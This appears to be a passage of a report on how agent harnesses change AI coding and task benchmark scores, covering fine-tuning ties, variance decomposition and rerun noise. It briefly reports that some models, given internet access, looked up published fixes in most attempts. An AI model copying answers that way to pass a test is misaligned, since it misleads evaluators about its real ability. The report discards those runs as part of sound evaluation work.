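Nobody outside Anthropic can easily test whether training tied Opus 4.5 to Claude Code, but researchers can test the general idea on open models. Developers often fine-tune a model on records of successful work in one harness. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, took several such models and ran them in other harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One model, tuned on records from the open-source harness OpenHands, fell by 29 points in mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines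 that gives the model only a command line. These are the percentages it solved before and after fine-tuning:

| Harness | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2 | 49.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8 | 46.0 | 19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6 | 35.8 | 8.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0 | 20.4 | 6.4 |

Fine-tuning causes only part of the divergence between harnesses, though Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that it is the cause. The original model also lost 11 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, and fine-tuning accounts for the other 18 points of the fine-tuned model's drop. Fine-tuning raised scores in every harness, so the model did learn something that carried over, but most of the benefit was lost in the two harnesses at the bottom of the table. The OpenHands scores are published figures, while Thangarajah and colleagues measured the rest themselves, which could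 account for some of the difference.

Another model's score fell even more, from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode. The model wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. The 8.4% therefore mostly measures the model's compatibility with OpenCode rather than its programming ability.

Thangarajah and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment, in which they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on 576 records of successful runs in Claude Code. The model's score rose by 10 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They present this as evidence that the model learned a general planning skill. The gains in the other two harnesses are consistent with that, but well over half of the improvement appeared only in the harness used for training.

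*Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) also found that tuned models consistently performed worse after changing harness, and much more so in one direction than in the other. *Orchard* (2026) reports that one tuned model produced no valid output outside its own harness. Orchard's own model, trained on records from two harnesses, scored between 45.0% and 64.3% across three harnesses, so training on more than one harness seems to reduce a model's dependence on the harness without removing it.

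Commercial developers have a reason to create this tie, since they sell the model and the harness together. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that its developer runs reinforcement learning in the harness that customers use, although earlier fine-tuning also included records from other harnesses. If Anthropic does something similar, the maintainers' first hypothesis is plausible for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in CORE-Agent, so any such tie does not necessarily stop a Claude model from doing well in other harnesses.

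### METR's comparison on longer tasks

When two harnesses produce different scores, the cause may just as easily be a weakness in one as a strength in the other. In February 2026 the research organisation METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own simpler harnesses and found no clear advantage for either. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

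For Opus 4.5, METR's harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5 it was Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has other copies of the model rate them. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe appeared better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

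METR checked several ways the test might have been unfair to the developers' harnesses. It read the logs of tasks where those harnesses did much worse, and rescored correct answers that the marking program had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. It also raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the preliminary result. However, METR tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI tuned for that harness.

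METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex did no better because they are designed for people who check in on the work, while the agents in its tests work alone. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, would finish by offering to do more, though there was no user. But agents on CORE-Bench work alone too, so this can't explain why Claude Code helped so much there. The difference is more likely due to the kind of work. CORE-Bench tasks all involve getting somebody else's code to run, which is close to what programmers use Claude Code for. METR's tasks are more varied, and some penalise habits that are harmless in ordinary programming. One task limited how many times the agent could query a function, and in several runs Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of its queries on a script that didn't print the results.

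Opus 4.5 did as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code on METR's tasks. The CORE-Bench comparison used CORE-Agent instead of a plain loop, so CORE-Agent itself may have caused much of the 36-point gap. Running Opus 4.5 in ReAct on the original 45 CORE-Bench tasks would test this directly.

### Grading a harness by the decisions it makes

A harness can also hide differences between models by doing the work for them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues described a case from their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026). The agent must collect trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes fails and sends duplicates. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

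The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing left to decide. The marking program was also faulty, because it checked the form of the submission and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose that every score should come with one of three levels:

- *L0:* the harness makes all the decisions that the test is meant to measure.
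- *L1:* the harness does the mechanical work, and the model makes one decision, here whether to retry or skip after a failed request.
- *L2:* the model makes all of these decisions and submits the records itself.

They then ran seven models on one task at L0 and L2, and marked each submission by comparing it with the true records. At L0, all seven submitted identical files and got a perfect score, so better marking alone would not have revealed any difference between them. At L2, four still got a perfect score, GPT-4o got 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 got 0.

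Their rule for interpreting a score is

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}},$$

where $D_{\text{claimed}}$ is the set of decisions that the benchmark claims to measure and $D_{\text{model}}$ the set that the harness leaves to the model. If a benchmark claims to test recovery from errors but the harness does all the retrying, its score describes the whole system and not the model.

The rule is sensible, but L2 is not neutral because it requires the model to write out every record again in its answer. Llama obtained about 83% of the records at L1, when the harness wrote the file, but submitted an empty file at L2. Its score of 0 therefore reflects trouble with copying and submitting data, an extra demand like those that Hu and Frank studied in smaller models. L1 was meant to separate the two problems, but it was uninformative here because the models never skipped in 120 attempts.

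The levels also wouldn't explain the CORE-Bench result. CORE-Agent and Claude Code both let the model choose which software to install and how to repair the code. They differ in their instructions, tools and handling of errors, which a count of decisions doesn't capture.

### One harness, the best harness, or disclosure

Using a common harness takes the fewest resources when comparing many models, and it prevents developers from gaining an advantage by working more on their own harnesses. A common harness can be simple. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) used one simple agent design on four programming benchmarks and matched or beat the developers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases. But even this design adapts its tools to what each family of models learned in training. A strictly identical harness can rank models in an order that doesn't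 hold under other harnesses, as CORE-Agent did with Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. After that result, the leaderboard's maintainers said they were considering harnesses suited to particular models.

Using each model's best harness gives a better idea of what the model can do, and of what a customer who chooses the harness carefully will get, but the best harness is hard to find. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four general harnesses on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT. For four of the five models, the best harness varied by benchmark.

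On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, Claude scored 57% and GPT 49% in OpenHands, but in a minimal harness called PI, Claude scored 30% and GPT 60%. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the rest of the run. GPT usually set its own limits, which may partly explain why it did so well there. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Choosing whichever harness scores best on the test tasks also rewards luck, as choosing the best prompt does.

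Evaluators can disclose the harness under either approach. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" listing the running environment, budgets, tools, context management, retry rules, logging, answer checks and agent permissions. They accept a fixed harness within one comparison but oppose requiring the same one everywhere, because that would build in choices that favour some models and would hide real improvements in harnesses.

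Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a developer from picking the harness that gives its model the best score. Beyond disclosure, Thangarajah and colleagues ask for a score in at least one harness that the model didn't train in. This would have helped with CORE-Bench. A card attached to Opus 4.5's first score would have shown that it came from CORE-Agent, but only another run could have shown that Claude Code would raise it to 78%.

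## Models and harnesses crossed, with repeated runs

In a crossed design, the evaluator runs every model in every harness, on the same tasks, several times. This can separate three explanations for a higher score after a change of harness: the new harness is better for every model, it suits one model in particular, or the score rose by chance. Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench nearly doubled after such a change, but that comparison alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

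### Splitting a score into its parts

Write $y_{mhr}$ for the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $r$. Then

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average over all harnesses minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the harness's average over all models minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the average score for that pair of model and harness minus the sum of $\mu$, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$. The residual $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the score of one run minus the pair's average.

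Here are made-up scores for two models in two harnesses, averaged over so many runs that luck is negligible:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Model H | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Mean | 55% | 65% | 60% |

Model H and Harness Y each have an effect of +5 points. Adding both to the grand mean of 60% gives 70%, which is exactly what H scores in Y. The effects also add up to the scores in the other three cells, so there is no interaction. H leads by 10 points in either harness, so testing in only one would still have measured the right gap. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that when models share a harness, an effect that shifts them all equally cancels out of the comparison.

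Now change two of the scores:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Model H | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mean | 55% | 65% | 60% |

Both model effects are now zero, although a different model leads by 10 points in each harness. The main effects predict 65% for both models in Y, but G scores 5 points higher and H scores 5 points lower. These differences are the interaction. Neither model has a single score that an evaluator could report without naming the harness. As with prompts, averaging across harnesses doesn't solve this, because the average depends on which harnesses the evaluator picked.

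Repeated runs help distinguish an interaction between model and harness from luck. If each score in the second table came from one run, G's extra 5 points in Y could come from either.

To compare the sizes of the parts, researchers square each one and add up the squares over all runs. If every pair has the same number of runs, the cross terms cancel, and

$$SS_{\text{total}} = SS_{\text{model}} + SS_{\text{harness}} + SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{runs}}.$$

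Each part then accounts for a share of the total variance. In the first table, the model and the harness each account for half. In the second, the harness and the interaction each account for half and the model accounts for none, but this doesn't mean that G and H are interchangeable.

### Five models and five harnesses on medical tasks

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, applied this decomposition to five open models with 26 to 120 billion weights and five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. Each pair attempted 107 tasks three times, with a different random seed each time, which made 8,025 attempts. The tasks were of four kinds: calculating clinical risk scores from a patient's record, answering questions about a long patient history, completing data workflows such as finding the clinical trials that a patient qualifies for, and handling insurance and referral cases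 in simulated web portals. These are the shares of variance, in percent:

| | Calculations | Patient histories | Data workflows | Web portals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73 | 47 | 36 | 73 | 58 |
| Harness | 5 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Interaction | 10 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 |
| Run-to-run | 12 | 13 | 40 | 8 | 18 |

Wang and colleagues add the harness and interaction rows together and attribute the total, about a quarter, to the harness. But the interaction belongs just as much to the model, and adding it to the model's share instead would bring that share to about 70%.

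On the web portal tasks, the effect of the harness clearly depended on the model. GPT-OSS-120B completed 26% of these tasks in Claude Code and at most 3% in any other harness. Qwen3.6-35B did about equally well in Claude Code (47%) and OpenClaw (46%). To look for causes, Wang and colleagues built a harness whose components they could switch off one at a time. Removing the tool for keeping a written plan lowered GPT-OSS's score on the portals by 18 points, to almost zero, and left Qwen's unchanged. Without the tool, GPT-OSS typically stopped after 63 turns instead of 176.

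Much of the harness effect came from whether the agent submitted an answer at all. For the calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues compared the five harnesses using only questions that the model had answered in all of them. Scores on these questions differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points. With the ZeroClaw harness, Qwen reached the one-hour limit on 50 of 96 calculation attempts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that splitting the variance of scores is misleading when some runs finish without a genuine attempt. It recommends analysing whether a run made a genuine attempt separately from how well the genuine attempts did.

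The shares also depend on the models in the study. Wang and colleagues divided the average variance across harnesses, holding the model fixed, by the average variance across models, holding the harness fixed. On patient histories, this ratio was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only the three in their main results. So with the same harnesses, dropping two models made the harness matter more than the model. They compare this with a ratio of 7.8 that Zhang and colleagues, who campaign for disclosing the harness, reported for three frontier models on part of SWE-bench.

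The model can account for a large share of the variance even when scores differ little. It accounts for 73% of the variance on the calculations, but no pair of model and harness averaged more than 0.16 out of 1 on them. Given the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, the leading harness's margin over the runner-up was clearly above zero in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type. In both, the model was GPT-OSS and the leading harness was Claude Code.

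### A rerun as the yardstick

The three seeds in *MedicalHarness* show how much whole scores vary from run to run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation task by task. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, then reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed. If swapping the harness changes no more task outcomes than repeating the run does, there is little reason to attribute those changes to the harness.

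Liu and Han separated the 45 hardest tasks from 447 others and cut off internet access. In earlier runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded those runs because counting them would have credited some models with fixes they had copied.

These are the numbers of hard tasks passed, with reruns after the commas. In two runs, technical faults left only 43 or 44 tasks to score.

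| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 19, 20 | 17, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 21, 23 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 22, 19 | 20, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 23, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |

Each harness came first with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses were within 1.5 points of each other. Claude Code had no advantage on these tasks even with Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, and on the easier set it led by about 2 points.

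Liu and Han counted flips, meaning tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. At the median, a rerun flipped 13% of the hard tasks, a change of harness also flipped 13%, and a change of model flipped 26%. Flips in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the pass rate can stay the same while many individual outcomes change. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of grading by AI judges, reports a similar pattern. The interaction between grading method and harness explained 0.0% of the variance in average ratings, yet the combination clearly affected which submissions got a different verdict.

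Harnesses also didn't seem to have particular tasks that they reliably won. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at tasks on which a pair of harnesses had different results in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 cases, and the winner changed in 7. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a moderate tendency, but they are evidence against a strong one.

Equal flip rates don't prove that the harness has no effect. Suppose a rerun flips 13% of tasks, and a new harness also reliably solves an extra 3% that the old one always fails. Switching harnesses would then be expected to flip about 16% of tasks (3% plus 13% of the remaining 97%). On 45 tasks, the difference between 13% and 16% is about one task. Liu and Han's stronger evidence against a general harness effect therefore comes from pass rates on the larger set, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when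 averaged over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

### Two exceptions, in opposite directions

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Liu and Han suspect that the limit on the length of a single response caused the gap. When Claude Code hit its limit, it prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended with a truncated response, and 33 of those failed.

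The limit probably explains only part of the deficit. Liu and Han raised it and reran the 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit it. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which could still be chance ($p = 0.076$). Even if the gain is real, it amounts to 6 or 7 tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the full set, which leaves most of the deficit unexplained.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was instead 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. The lead held up when Liu and Han reran both harnesses, but it is the largest of 21 such comparisons on the hard set, and they offer no mechanism for it. On the larger set, the same model's scores in the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points. Neither exception shows that OpenCode is a good or bad harness in general.

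Results for the same model also show that a single run can mislead, even with 445 tasks. In the first run on the larger set, its scores with the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that would have been reported as a harness effect if this had been the only run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

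### What 45 tasks and 445 tasks can detect

Liu and Han compared pairs of single runs with McNemar's exact test, which ignores the tasks on which both runs had the same outcome. If the harnesses are equally good, each remaining task is like a coin toss between them. When all $d$ of these tasks favour the same harness, the test gives

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d.$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.063 when two runs disagree on five tasks and 0.031 when they disagree on six. So a difference can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 unless the runs disagree on at least six tasks. Two runs on the hard set disagree on about six of the 45, so the result is barely significant even if every disagreement goes the same way.

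At that rate of disagreement, a true difference of 13 points on 45 tasks has only about a 50% chance of being statistically significant. No difference on so few tasks reaches an 80% chance, the usual standard for an adequate test, but a difference of about 5 points on 445 tasks does. Liu and Han mention a developer that advertises a 2.4-point gain from its own harness. Detecting a gain that small with one run of each harness would take roughly 2,000 tasks.

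These limits assume that the runs disagree on about 14% of tasks. A very large harness effect creates more disagreements and is easier to detect, so the limits are no reason to dismiss the gap of 16 tasks out of 45 on CORE-Bench. They do apply to most of the differences in Liu and Han's table, so the lack of a clear winner for a given model is only weak evidence that its harnesses are equally good.

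### Why other studies find larger or smaller harness effects

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, model effects spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.2 times the 0.087 spanned by harness effects. A high ratio is unsurprising because the eight models varied so widely, from GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6.

Liu and Han's results on the hard tasks show how much this matters. Across all seven models, average pass rates differ by up to 56 points between models and 1.5 points between harnesses, a ratio of about 37. Among DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview, which are close in ability, the ranges are 10 and 5 points, and the ratio drops to 2. Part of those 5 points is noise that averages out over more models. Still, someone choosing among three similar models has much more reason to consider the harness than someone choosing between GPT-5 nano and Opus.

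In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of the run. Adding the harness then explained more of the remaining variance than adding the model did.

Controlling for price can hide most of what a stronger, more expensive model can do. Suppose a tenfold rise in price usually goes with 20 more points of accuracy, and a strong model costs ten times as much as a weak one and scores 20 points higher. The regression attributes all 20 points to price and none to the model. This is reasonable for a buyer with a fixed budget, who wants to know what gives the most accuracy for the money.

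Harnesses do differ a lot in price and token use. Gundlach and colleagues found cases where changing the harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, mostly within the margin of error, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but under 10% more with Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks. Here too, the effect depends on the combination of model and harness. Mini-SWE-agent sends by far the shortest instructions, yet it used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

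Another weakness of the leaderboard data is that most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so Gundlach and colleagues had to compare them mostly with a single general-purpose harness. They acknowledge that many of the other harnesses would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

Harnesses in general look more important when a comparison includes a poor harness, or a good one badly connected to the test. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, on which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. According to Liu and Han, one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Liu and Han avoided a similar problem with OpenCode. It normally downloads a search program, which it could not have done offline, so they installed the program in advance. The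 small differences they found are therefore between mature, working coding harnesses, on a benchmark that developers of such harnesses know well.

Time limits, like a bad connection, can increase a harness's effect on the score. *How good is your harness?* finds that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. *Benchmarks as Software* finds that on the corrected version, 2.1, moving an OpenAI model from Codex to a simpler harness, Terminus-2, lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time per task closed that gap, so the simpler harness had mainly made the model slower, and the size of the harness effect depended on the time limit.

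Noise on this benchmark is harder to judge. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that the gaps between harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are much larger than most of the published standard errors, which come from at least five attempts per task. But repeating the same 89 tasks doesn't show how the agents would do on other tasks. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population and finds that 24 of the 25 differences between neighbours in the ranking are within the noise. Large gaps between harnesses can still exceed the noise when it is estimated this way, but a small improvement in rank is no evidence that either the model or the harness is better.

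### The 28-point gap on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran each of five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions, and found large harness effects. GAIA's questions require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain ReAct loop and 84% in a harness that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The effect of the harness varied between models (interaction test, $p < 0.0001$). GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points across the three harnesses.

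The 28 points can't be attributed to the loop alone, because ReAct gave the models a web browser, while the other two harnesses gave them a search tool and a text editor. The third harness, which writes a plan and then carries it out, had the same tools as the one with a rater, and Opus benefited about equally from both. Starace therefore regards the comparison between those two as the clean test of structure. The tools may explain much of the gap with ReAct, but so could planning ahead, which both of the other harnesses require.

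A software fault also interrupted many of Opus's attempts in the two structured harnesses. The 28-point gap excludes those attempts, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Counting them as failures understates those harnesses' performance, but excluding them may overstate it if the fault was more common on difficult questions. The true gap could be anywhere between the two figures.

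Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which may have made the harness matter more than usual. A harness that requires a written plan makes the model do some of the thinking it would have done unprompted with reasoning on. Liu and Han found a related effect with Qwen3.6-35B on the hard coding tasks. Switching off its reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses.

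### Harness gains in units of training compute

Points on GAIA and points on SWE-bench aren't comparable, so it is hard to say from them which harness effect is larger. An earlier approach was to convert each improvement into the extra pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. If $S(C, h)$ is the score of a model trained with compute $C$ in harness $h$, the compute-equivalent gain from replacing harness $h_0$ with $h_1$ is the number $k$ for which

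$$S(kC, h_0) = S(C, h_1).$$

Gundlach and colleagues report that Davidson and colleagues used this unit in 2023 to measure several kinds of improvement made after pretraining, and found that some were equivalent to a 10- to 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. One agent harness, LATS, was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase. These estimates predate current harnesses and models.

The conversion puts harnesses and models on one scale, but it needs a reliable curve of scores against compute, and developers rarely publish the data needed to draw one. It also gives a different $k$ for each model when models and harnesses interact. In the second made-up table, moving from X to Y would have the same effect as a lot of extra compute for Model G, while $k$ would be exactly 1 for Model H.
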